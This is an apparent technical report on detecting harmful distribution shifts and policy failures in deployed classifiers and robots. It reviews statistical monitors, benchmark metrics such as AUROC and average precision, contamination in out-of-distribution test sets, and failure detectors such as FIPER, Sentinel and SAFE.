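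### Ignoring harmless change

With enough data, a two-sample test can detect differences that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant shift between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. They judged the shift harmless. They suggest labeling the new inputs that a domain classifier finds most distinctive and checking whether the deployed model gets them wrong.

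Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, monitor the error rate itself. They compute an upper bound on the model's error on familiar data and, after each new labeled input, a lower bound on its error in deployment. The alarm sounds when

lower bound in deployment > upper bound on familiar data + tolerance

If the error on familiar inputs is at most 12.5% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm only when the lower confidence bound on the deployed error exceeds 17.5%. The bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

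In a test on digits with a tolerance of 10 points, motion blur and a zigzag drawn over the image didn't consistently trigger the alarm. Moving the digit did, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. The network had learned from clean, centered digits, so how severe a shift looked to a person was a poor predictor of its effect on the network.

The guarantee also holds if the data drift, provided the inputs are independent, but the monitor then tracks the average error since the start. If a model has a 5% error rate for 1,000 inputs and 20% afterward, this average passes 10% only after another 500 inputs and about 100 more errors. Starting a new test at every time step keeps the early inputs from diluting the later errors, but again allows occasional false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method that the expected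 detection delay shortens as the shift becomes more harmful.

This kind of monitoring requires labels, which may arrive late or never. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few true labels with synthetic ones. Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), needs no labels for the new data. It trains extra classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the training data and disagree with it on the new inputs. The two goals are weighted so that agreeing on one training example counts for more than disagreeing on the whole new batch. If the training data determine the answers for the new inputs, disagreement should be hard to learn. Detectron repeats the procedure on held-out inputs from the training distribution to measure how much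 disagreement is normal.

The table shows detection rates with 10 and with 50 new inputs, at a false alarm rate of 5%:

| Test | Newly collected CIFAR-10 photos | Tissue slides from other hospitals | Heart patients from other health systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron | 35%, 92% | 97%, 100% | 45%, 100% |
| Classifier's probabilities | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% | 13%, 46% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3%, 4% | 11%, 59% | 15%, 98% |
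| MMD on learned features | 24%, 5% | 42%, 69% | 9%, 27% |

All three shifts made the deployed models less accurate, so these results show that the test can detect harmful shifts, but not that it avoids raising alarms for harmless ones. Disagreement also doesn't always indicate an error, since a very flexible classifier might learn to disagree on inputs that the deployed one handles correctly. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that too much training eventually produces disagreement on everything. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a disagreement test that doesn't require retraining the deployed model and is designed to avoid raising an alarm when a shift is harmless.

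### A broken performance bound

A robot can often measure how well it did without anyone labeling its actions. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, use this to detect shifts that make a policy worse. They first train a policy with a *PAC-Bayes bound*, a limit B on its average cost in new environments from the training distribution, which holds with a chosen probability such as 99%. The cost of each trial is between 0 and 1. If n trials in new environments have an average cost of A > B, the p-value for "the policy does no worse here than in training" is at most

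exp(−2n(A − B)²)

A simulated robot arm trained to lift mugs had an upper bound of 0.1 on its failure rate. If it fails to lift three out of four new objects, the p-value is at most exp(−2 · 4 · 0.65²) = 0.034. When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, their method raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and three with a real arm. Smaller declines take far more trials to detect. If the failure rate rose only to 0.2, it would take about 150 trials to bring the bound on the p-value down to 0.05.

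The performance test was also compared with novelty scores on a simulated drone that steers between obstacles. When a change to the obstacles barely affected the policy's average performance, the maximum softmax probability raised an alarm on all the batches of ten environments and MaxLogit on 98.6%, compared with 0.1% for the performance test. With a real drone, the performance test detected strong wind from a fan, which doesn't show in the depth images the policy receives. But ten flights through narrower gaps were not enough to trigger an alarm, and in simulation the novelty scores detected slightly harder environments more often than the performance test did. The performance test avoids unnecessary alarms partly because it requires more evidence of harm.

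### Why an agent's own stream misleads the tests

The guarantees above require independent or exchangeable data, but a robot's successive states are generally neither. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.95 with the previous one, and the correlation decays geometrically as scores get further apart. Two hundred consecutive scores then give about as precise an estimate of the mean as six independent ones. A test that treats them as independent has a false alarm rate of about 39% instead of 5%. An engineer can raise the threshold to correct this, but the 0.2 shift from the dusty camera is then hard to detect because it is only half a standard error.

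The policy also affects which states appear in the data. A delivery robot that spends a week on one floor collects a different mix of images than it did in training, even if every image is familiar. Because the MMD test shuffles individual states, it counts such differences as evidence of a shift.

Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found that rewards in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, stayed correlated for hundreds of steps and that their variance changed over the course of a rollout. They therefore treat each rollout as the independent unit. To set the threshold, they draw whole rollouts at random from a reference set, join them into artificial histories and run the complete monitoring procedure on each history. They choose the threshold that only 5% of these histories cross. In three simulated environments, false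 alarm rates were close to 5%.

Greenberg and Mannor also weight the rewards in proportion to 1ᵀΣ⁻¹, where Σ is the rewards' covariance matrix, so noisy steps count less. Suppose two independent rewards have variances of 1 and 100, and both drop by 1. Their plain sum falls by 0.2 standard deviations, but the weighted sum falls by 1.0. In a pendulum task, a test on the plain average failed to detect that control costs had tripled, while the weighted tests always detected the increase, usually within a few rollouts. The weighting can make detection worse if rewards rise slightly at the heavily weighted steps and fall elsewhere, as they did with a longer pendulum. Greenberg and Mannor therefore recommend running weighted and standard tests together.

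Resampling rollouts doesn't help if the tasks have changed, as with the robot that stays on one floor. An engineer could compare only rollouts with similar tasks, or test a model's errors in predicting the next state from the current state and action. These errors depend less on where the robot goes, although the model may still predict better in some places than others. Correlated streams of text and images were also an open problem when Rabanser and colleagues wrote. More recently, Aljaafari and colleagues combined CUSUM with their two-feature detector for agents.

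### Delay and the first harmful action

If a test needs four attempts at lifting a bowl, the robot may fail three times before the alarm. That is acceptable if the arm loses its grip, but not if each failure is a drone crash. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect anything until the robot has performed poorly, and suggest using predicted performance instead.

Pooling inputs delays the alarm, and the harm this allows depends on what the test pools. Greenberg and Mannor's test can raise an alarm partway through a rollout, possibly before a slow decline becomes dangerous. A test that pools rollouts comes too late for the robot that fails first, but its alarm can still prompt engineers to withdraw the policy from the rest of a fleet. A robot that could do serious damage on its first unfamiliar input still needs an alarm for single inputs. If both alarms run together,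 each can have half of the allowed false alarm rate.

The choice of cost function can also let the test use near misses as evidence before the first crash. Farid and colleagues' drone incurs a cost whenever it comes within a set distance of an obstacle. With a limit of 500 millimeters, passing at 250 millimeters gives a cost of 0.5. This works for a drone that gradually drifts closer to obstacles, but not for one that flies normally until it hits a pane of glass its sensor can't detect.

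## Do benchmark scores show how a detector will do in deployment?

Engineers choosing among detectors usually start from published scores. Most of these scores come from test sets where unfamiliar inputs are common, but a deployed policy may rarely encounter them.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. This is the result for 100,000 inputs:

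| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unfamiliar inputs | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 familiar inputs | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, an engineer would need to test about 3,000 independent familiar inputs and get no false alarms.

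The AUROC barely reflects how a detector performs at false alarm rates from 0 to 0.1%. It is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate, and this range takes up a thousandth of the curve's width. A detector that catches nothing in this range can still have an AUROC of 0.999.

A detector can still be worth using when only 2% of its alarms are genuine. If every genuine alarm prevents harm, this detector prevents 95 harmful misses but raises 4,995 false alarms, so its benefits outweigh its harms when a miss is more than about 53 times as harmful as a false alarm. A robot that only slows down for a second at each alarm could easily meet that condition, but one that calls a human operator each time might not.

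Some metrics have a base rate built in. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) reports a "detection error" that weights familiar and unfamiliar inputs as if they were equally common. On this metric, the detector above has an error of 5%, and one that never raises an alarm has an error of 50%. If only one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the detector above is still wrong on 5% of inputs, but the one that never raises an alarm is wrong on only 0.1%.

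### Three metrics for one detector

Of the ten lander moments from the start of the report, the five familiar ones had scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the five unfamiliar ones had scores of 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10. If each familiar score occurred 100 times as often, the AUROC and FPR95 would stay the same, because both depend only on rates within each group.

The *precision–recall curve* does change. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, and recall is the detection rate. A common estimate of the area under this curve is the *average precision*, which is the mean of the precision values recorded each time a lower threshold lets the detector catch another unfamiliar case. In the original set these values are 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/7. With 500 familiar moments they are 1, 1, 1, 4/104 and 5/205.

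| Metric | 5 familiar, 5 unfamiliar | 500 familiar, 5 unfamiliar | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.88 | Which score to develop further, before anyone has chosen a threshold |
| FPR95 | 40% | 40% | Whether the false alarms are tolerable if the system must catch nearly everything |
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.61 | Which score wastes less of a reviewer's time at this base rate |

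*Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) therefore reports average precision separately for each share of unfamiliar cases. Each figure still averages over many thresholds, while a deployed system uses only one. At a threshold of 5.5, only 4 of the 104 alarms in the larger toy set are correct.

Many researchers recommend the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) over the AUROC when the cases to catch are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the AUPRC is not generally better and can favor improvements for groups in which such cases are more frequent. A company using the AUPRC to choose a detector for robots in many buildings could end up with one that works best in the buildings where most shifts happen, at the expense of the others.

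Papers use the name FPR95 for two quantities that can differ widely. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports the share of familiar cases flagged, while the graph survey reports the share of unfamiliar cases missed. If scores are Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for familiar cases and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 for unfamiliar ones, the first measure gives 90% of familiar cases flagged and the second gives 43% of unfamiliar cases missed.

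Real detectors can also rank differently on different metrics. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) compared eleven scores on many ImageNet networks. With one transformer, ViM had the highest AUROC, 0.899, but detected only 45% of unfamiliar images at a 5% false alarm rate. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.863 but detected 49% at the same false alarm rate.

### Familiar objects in "unfamiliar" test sets

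Bitterwolf and colleagues also checked the test sets themselves. They count an image as unfamiliar only if it shows no object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even in the background. In random samples of 400 images per dataset, many images failed this test:

| Test set | Images with a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
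| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some overlaps with ImageNet's classes were visible from the labels. Places has a "hayfield" class, and ImageNet has "hay". Others were accidental, such as zebras in images labeled as "striped" textures. One photo showed a flying fox with oranges, an ImageNet class, in the background. A strong network confidently recognized the oranges, which the test counted as a missed detection. A weaker network mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the test counted it as a successful detection.

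Even a perfect detector would score poorly on Species, because 57% of the test images show familiar objects. If it let 95% of familiar images pass, it would appear to miss 0.57 × 95%, or 54%, of the test set, and its AUROC would be about 0.72. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images of familiar objects from their Species sample, a vision transformer's miss rate dropped by 26 percentage points with the maximum softmax probability and by 33 with the Mahalanobis distance, so the contamination had hidden part of the Mahalanobis distance's advantage.

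They then built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), 5,879 images in 64 classes, and inspected every image themselves. For a pretrained vision transformer, the best detection method changed from ViM on the older datasets to the Mahalanobis distance on NINCO, and the relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth place to second. Cleaning may not explain all of these changes, since NINCO also contains different objects. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO and the hand-filtered ImageNet-OOD as evaluation sets, but SSB-hard and Textures are still in use.

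Even on clean test data, an average can hide serious failures on particular classes. The best combination of model and detector on NINCO, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, missed 27.5% of images on average at a 5% false alarm rate. It missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, 84% of donuts and no Mexican lime cactuses.

Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 "unit tests" made of synthetic images, such as stripes, noise and plain colors, which any good detector should catch. With a pretrained convolutional network, ViM had the best AUROC on NINCO but missed every all-black, all-white and gray image. The maximum softmax probability caught all of them. A robot whose camera fails could easily receive a black image, so ViM may be a worse choice for that robot than the maximum softmax probability, even though it scored higher on NINCO.

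### How selection raises published scores

Many detectors have settings that researchers tune on unfamiliar data. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) found that the results of ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance depended on which unfamiliar dataset researchers used for tuning. For instance, images of digits or letters were the best tuning data for detecting pictures of clothing.

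Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that OpenOOD still tunes its ImageNet detectors on images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of its test sources. They instead tune detectors using only the training data. They retrain the network without some of its classes, treat those classes as unfamiliar, and repeat this with different classes.

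On ImageNet's far shifts, the switch in tuning method lowered the AUROC of PLF, a detector with seven settings, from 0.953 to 0.919. ReAct, which has one setting, fell only from 0.937 to 0.926, so it then scored higher than PLF. A difference of this size can change how detectors rank, although Mondal and colleagues call the two tuning methods' results generally comparable. The choice of tuning data can matter far more. With a CIFAR-100 network tested on handwritten digits, PLF had an AUROC of 0.518 after tuning on random noise and 0.787 after tuning on held-out classes. The AUROC of the nearest-neighbor score, which also has one setting, changed by less than 0.01.

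A detector's score also depends on which unfamiliar datasets it is tested on. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023), with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, ODIN's AUROC ranged from about 0.57 to 1.00 across 150 unfamiliar datasets. A paper that happened to test on five of the easy ones could report near-perfect detection with no error in its calculations.

Easy test sets sometimes contain a cue unrelated to novelty. If the familiar photos are sharp and the unfamiliar ones are enlarged thumbnails, a detector can separate them by blur alone. Bitterwolf and colleagues guarded against such cues by giving their synthetic images the sizes and file formats of random ImageNet photos. An engineer can look for others by trying to separate the two datasets using only resolution, file size or brightness.

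Picking the best detector after seeing the results adds another bias. Suppose ten detectors all have a true average AUROC of 0.80 across possible shifts, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the ten scores will then be about 0.85 on average. The same effect makes offline reinforcement learning choose actions whose values it has overestimated. Testing the chosen detector again on shifts that weren't used to choose it corrects this bias.

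### Which score prevents the most errors?

Guérin and colleagues want monitors graded on the errors they catch. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) did this for image classifiers on a large scale in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They compared novelty scores with confidence scores from three neighboring research fields that had rarely compared methods. The classifiers were trained on six datasets, including wildlife photos and tissue slides, and tested on shifts ranging from image corruptions and unseen subclasses, such as a new breed of a known animal, to entirely new classes.

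The *area under the risk–coverage curve*, or AURC, is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose a classifier's four answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Accepting the first one, two, three or four answers gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is their average, 0.15. A second classifier's answers are right, right, wrong and wrong. It is more confident in both right answers than in either wrong one, so its AUROC is 1, compared with 0.67 for the first classifier. But its AURC is worse, at 0.21, because it makes more errors.

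A detector that changes the classifier itself can have a worse AUROC for errors but a better AURC. ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to estimate confidence, had a better AUROC for errors on the CIFAR datasets than a softmax score averaged over 50 randomly thinned copies of the network. But the averaging made the classifier more accurate, and the averaged score had the better AURC on CIFAR-100, at 6.7% compared with ConfidNet's 7.3%.

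The table shows the AURC for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The values also depend on how many unfamiliar images each test contains, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test photos | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen subclasses | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted photos | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes, CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
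| New classes, TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| New classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

No published method beat the softmax baselines across the full range of shifts. The baselines were best or close to best on every kind of shift except new classes, where novelty scores often did better.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that many earlier comparisons may have understated the baseline's performance. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, very confident softmax values round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. With 64-bit numbers, the baseline's AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.859 to 0.949 for the vision transformer.

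The study tested neither nearest-neighbor nor energy scores, and newer detectors may do better. Its new-class tests also left out familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so those results don't measure ordinary errors. Still, the study is good evidence that a detector's lead on new classes doesn't carry over to the errors a classifier makes under milder shifts.

### The case for standard benchmarks

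Without shared tests, every research group could choose its own datasets, tuning rules and baselines, and nobody could tell whether a new detector scored higher because it was better or because its test data were easier. OpenOOD made it possible to compare detectors on images, and Mittag and colleagues do the same for policies. They publish the trained lander policy and the complete results, and they give every detector the same recorded rollouts with no access to the simulator. Shared tests also make errors easier to find. Bitterwolf and colleagues could measure the contamination because so many papers had used the same public datasets.

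Li and colleagues object that new methods keep improving results on known benchmarks while the scores still measure the wrong thing. Better test sets can reveal this problem but can't fix it. Benchmarks are more reliable for rejecting a detector than for approving one. If a detector misses every black image, that is a reason not to put it on a robot with a camera, but an AUROC of 0.95 on animals and plants is little help in predicting how often that robot will stop in a corridor.

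Results from still images are especially hard to carry over to a policy, because an alarm that stops or slows the robot also changes what it sees next. Practical criteria also matter, such as the detection delay, consequences of errors and required computation that Lu and colleagues mention in their survey.

### What an evaluation must report

Before an engineer relies on a result for a deployed policy, the evaluation should state:

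- what counts as a case to catch, whether an unfamiliar input or a wrong action, and who checked the labels;
- the detection and false alarm rates at the threshold the system will use, per rollout as well as per step;
- the share of alarms that would be genuine at several plausible base rates;
- the result for each kind of shift, including simple sensor failures;
- which data the researchers used for tuning, and how many detectors they tried before choosing this one;
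- how a simple baseline did under the same conditions;
- the delay between the start of a fault and the alarm, with scores compared at matched times so that normal drift doesn't count as detection;
- what happened when the policy, the detector and the fallback ran together.

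## Does an unfamiliar input mean that the policy will act wrongly?

Guérin and colleagues measured how many of an image classifier's errors a detector would catch if it never confused familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They knew which dataset each test image came from, so they could simulate this detector by rejecting every unfamiliar image and accepting every familiar one.

### What a perfect detector misses

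The familiar data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, each paired with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes, three of brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three of images from adversarial attacks. Testing two networks on all 27 pairs gave 54 tests. In the 18 tests with new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. It usually caught a smaller share when the unfamiliar images were altered or attacked versions of familiar ones.

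The errors it misses are those on familiar images, and their share depends on the mix of inputs. In the brightness test from the start of the report, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 6.3% of the original photos and 44.8% of those brightened by a factor of three. With 10,000 familiar photos and various numbers of unfamiliar ones, a perfect detector would do as follows:

| Unfamiliar images | Errors on familiar images | Errors on unfamiliar images | Share of errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
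|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from new classes | 630 | 10,000 | 94% | 0 |
| 10,000 brightened photos | 630 | 4,480 | 88% | 5,520 |
| 100 from new classes | 630 | 100 | 14% | 0 |

When only about one image in a hundred is unfamiliar, even perfect detection of unfamiliar images misses most of the network's errors, because most occur on familiar images. The detector also rejects thousands of brightened photos that the network classifies correctly.

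Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that their ranking depended on whether they were judged on catching the network's errors or on catching unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training embeddings and flags anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out on unfamiliar images. Fitting it only to training images that the network classified correctly raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. Many robot studies do something similar by fitting their detectors only to successful rollouts.

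### Novel observations and uncertain actions

A robot's individual actions are hard to grade, so these studies usually label a whole rollout as a success or a failure. Römer and colleagues used five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking them, pushing a T-shaped object into place, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They created unfamiliar conditions by changing, for example, the size of the blocks or the starting position of the rope.

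FIPER is a detector for policies that plan a short sequence of actions, called an *action chunk*, carry out the first part and then plan again. It computes two scores. For the first, it applies random network distillation to the policy's embedding of its observations and adds up the novelty over recent steps. For the second, it samples many chunks for the same observation and measures the entropy of the planned positions.

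Variance would be a poor measure of uncertainty here. Suppose half of the sampled plans pass 10 cm to the left of a pillar and half pass 10 cm to the right. The policy has two clear options, but the standard deviation is 10 cm. If the plans were instead spread evenly across those 20 cm, many would hit the pillar, yet the standard deviation would be only 5.8 cm. Entropy ranks the two cases correctly. With positions sorted into 1 cm bins, it is 0.7 nats for the two options and 3.0 nats for the even spread.

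FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues compared this rule with an alarm on either score, using three kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | Both scores: failures caught | Both scores: successes passed | Either score: failures caught | Either score: successes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quantile at each time | 91% | 65% | 100% | 5% |
| Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 98% | 18% |
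| Constant conformal threshold | 59% | 87% | 93% | 43% |

The main result of 91% uses a threshold with no guaranteed limit on false alarms. The two conformal thresholds guarantee a limit, but only for successes in familiar conditions.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, so guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.67 for novelty alone, 0.74 for action uncertainty alone and 0.78 for both together. Adding novelty helped more on some tasks than others. On the chair-pushing task, each score reached 0.80 alone, and combining them raised this to 0.96. On the T-pushing task, action uncertainty reached 0.71, and adding novelty didn't change that. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and kind of threshold using results on these same tasks, so all these figures may be somewhat high.

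### Success in unfamiliar conditions

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), Agia, Sinha and colleagues trained a policy for two mobile robot arms that close a box together. It succeeded in 91% of simulated rollouts with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. They tested three novelty scores, each based on embeddings from a different network. With the unfamiliar boxes, all three scores flagged every rollout, including the successful ones.

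Results that pool familiar and unfamiliar rollouts can hide this problem. Suppose there are 100 rollouts with familiar boxes and 100 with unfamiliar ones, and a detector flags exactly the unfamiliar ones. It catches 59 of the 68 failures and passes 91 of the 132 successes. Its balanced accuracy is a respectable 0.78, even though it gives no information about which of the unfamiliar rollouts will fail.

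Römer and colleagues therefore also compared successes in unfamiliar conditions with failures in familiar ones. Their novelty score was clearly higher, on average, for the failures. That is encouraging, but a difference in averages is weak evidence that a score can tell individual successes from failures. Another novelty score in their comparison had a larger gap between its averages for successes and failures, yet it passed only 24% of successes.

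Results for the T-pushing task also depend on how a detector adds up its scores. Agia and colleagues found that novelty tracked failure well on this task. Römer and colleagues used data from that study, but their novelty score had a balanced accuracy of only 0.55. One likely reason is that Agia and colleagues summed scores over the whole rollout, and failed rollouts tend to last longer. If every step scores 1, a 100-step success totals 100 and a 300-step failure totals 300. Römer and colleagues found that such totals worked much better on tasks where failures last longer than successes, and that the alarms came late. Rollout length may therefore explain some of the apparent link between novelty and failure.

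*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* treats failure detection as novelty detection because the demonstrations used in imitation learning are successes. The most consistent score for its detector, FAIL-Detect, uses a flow that turns embeddings of successful observations into Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the noise vector that the flow produces for a new observation. It omits the likelihood's volume term because that term is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 0.76 in simulation and 0.74 on real robots. Picking the best score separately for each setting makes these figures optimistic.

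In the unfamiliar condition in simulation, the camera moved up by 10 cm partway through the rollout, and thresholds set on familiar rollouts still worked well. On the real robots, the unfamiliar conditions were a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or a green towel instead of the white and gray ones from training. Most scores did worse there with thresholds set on familiar rollouts, and some flagged nearly every successful rollout.

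The paper argues that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. That is reasonable if the quality of the movement matters, but researchers then need to define failure before they see the alarms. Setting the threshold on successful rollouts from the new conditions also helped, but engineers can collect those rollouts only for conditions they already know about, so this doesn't help with unexpected ones.

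### Failures with different signs

Sentinel, the detector that Agia and colleagues built, measures how consistent a policy's successive plans are, not how novel its inputs are. Each time the policy replans, its new chunk of actions overlaps with the part of the old chunk that it hasn't carried out yet. Sentinel samples many versions of both chunks and measures how much their distributions differ over the overlap. A policy that keeps switching between passing a pillar on the left and on the right gets a high score. With the unfamiliar boxes, this measure detected 99% of failures and raised no alarm on 93% of successes.

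It works less well when the policy consistently does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place. In tests with mostly such failures, it caught 44% of failures. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to check from video of the rollout whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two methods caught 93%. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which may be fast enough for a stalled robot but not for one about to hit something.

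*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines plan consistency with novelty for *vision-language-action models*, large policies that take camera images and a written instruction. Its novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance of the policy's last-layer features. It measures consistency by comparing plans the robot has already produced, so it doesn't need to sample extra ones. The detector raises an alarm if either score is too high.

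The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for four combinations of a real-robot task and a policy. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the failure rate differs between rows.

| Task and policy | Plan inconsistency | Novelty | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

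Novelty tended to work better when the policy repeated a failed action in a loop or fell back on default movements that didn't fit the scene, while plan inconsistency worked better when the robot made fast, jerky movements. Adding novelty made the detector more reliable across tasks, but it can weaken a score that already works, as it did in the kitchen. These results are averaged over thresholds, so they don't contradict Römer and colleagues' finding that raising an alarm on either score can flag most successful runs.

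Both scores can miss failures in which a robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its features and plans may look normal. Similarly, a classifier can mislabel a familiar image.

### Learning what failure looks like

A policy that follows written instructions will often receive new ones, so treating every unfamiliar task as a failure would defeat the policy's purpose. *SAFE* instead trains a small network to detect failures from the policy's internal features, using labeled successes and failures from several tasks. When the researchers plotted these features, failed rollouts from different tasks clustered in the same region. In one example, the features entered this region when the robot dropped a pot.

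On tasks left out of the detector's training, *SAFE* had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.739 for a nearest-neighbor score, 0.710 for FAIL-Detect's flow score and 0.660 for random network distillation. None of these three was a pure novelty score in this test, because the researchers gave them failure data too and subtracted a score for unfamiliarity relative to failures from one for unfamiliarity relative to successes. The comparison therefore shows that a trained classifier used the labels better, but not how much failure data improves on novelty alone. The classifier's advantage was small on tasks included in training, where the best version of *SAFE* reached 0.823 and the nearest-neighbor score 0.813.

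*SAFE* gives every step of a failed rollout the same label, although the robot may have worked properly until it dropped something. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) instead use the labels to train a detector whose highest score in a failed rollout should exceed its highest in a successful one. They also train it so that scores in a failed rollout stay higher after their sharpest rise than before it. For OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, the detector's balanced accuracy was 0.85 on tasks seen in training and 0.83 on unseen ones.

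The Mahalanobis distance, again with access to failure data, fell from 0.67 to 0.51 in the same test. But with a different policy and different tasks, the nearest-neighbor score rose from 0.54 on seen tasks to 0.70 on unseen ones.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which lowered the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear classifier on one layer's activations to recognize the steps just before a failure. Like *SAFE*, the classifier learns from labeled failures, so its results are not evidence about novelty scores.

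Within failed episodes, the best of three layers had an AUROC of 0.972. This probably overstates performance on new episodes, because the test episodes had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the training episodes. The steps before a failure also tend to come late in an episode, so a classifier that tracked only task progress might score well. Without retraining, the AUROC was 0.689 when the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it.

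The steps just before a failure are also rare, which helps explain why the area under the precision–recall curve was only 0.352 despite the AUROC of 0.972. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from episodes with unaltered images, the classifier gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode in those episodes. Some of these warnings may have been correct, since the policy failed in 43 of 100 episodes even with unaltered images, but an operator would still find it hard to act on several warnings per episode.

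Researchers face a similar problem with language models, which can give a false answer to an ordinary question. An out-of-distribution score may miss such an answer because it may not look unusual. To detect false answers, researchers use the probabilities of the generated words, agreement between several answers to the same question, or classifiers trained on the model's internal features. *SAFE* also tested scores based on token probabilities on robot policies that generate actions as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. On unseen tasks, these scores had average AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.62. These low values match earlier findings for language models, where comparing several answers usually works better than using word probabilities.

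### When novelty predicts error

A novelty score is more likely to predict errors if it is computed from features that affect the policy's actions, so Römer and colleagues use the policy's own embedding. In the box-closing test, a score based on that embedding raised an alarm after 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 8.2 and 15.5 seconds for scores based on embeddings from two general image networks. But it still flagged every successful run with an unfamiliar box, so using the policy's embedding doesn't guarantee that only failures raise an alarm.

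A score can also respond to features that are too simple. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* reports that learned scores sometimes relied more on basic information about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. An engineer can check for such problems by changing one thing at a time and comparing the effects on the score and the failure rate.

It also matters how long the novelty lasts, because a policy can often recover from one strange image, but its errors can compound over a series of them. When Römer and colleagues used only the current step, their detector flagged most successful rollouts. Adding up scores over a window greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Seligmann and colleagues, however, found that their novelty score needed no smoothing, while their measure of plan inconsistency needed a lot. The right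 window depends on the score and on how quickly a wrong action does damage.

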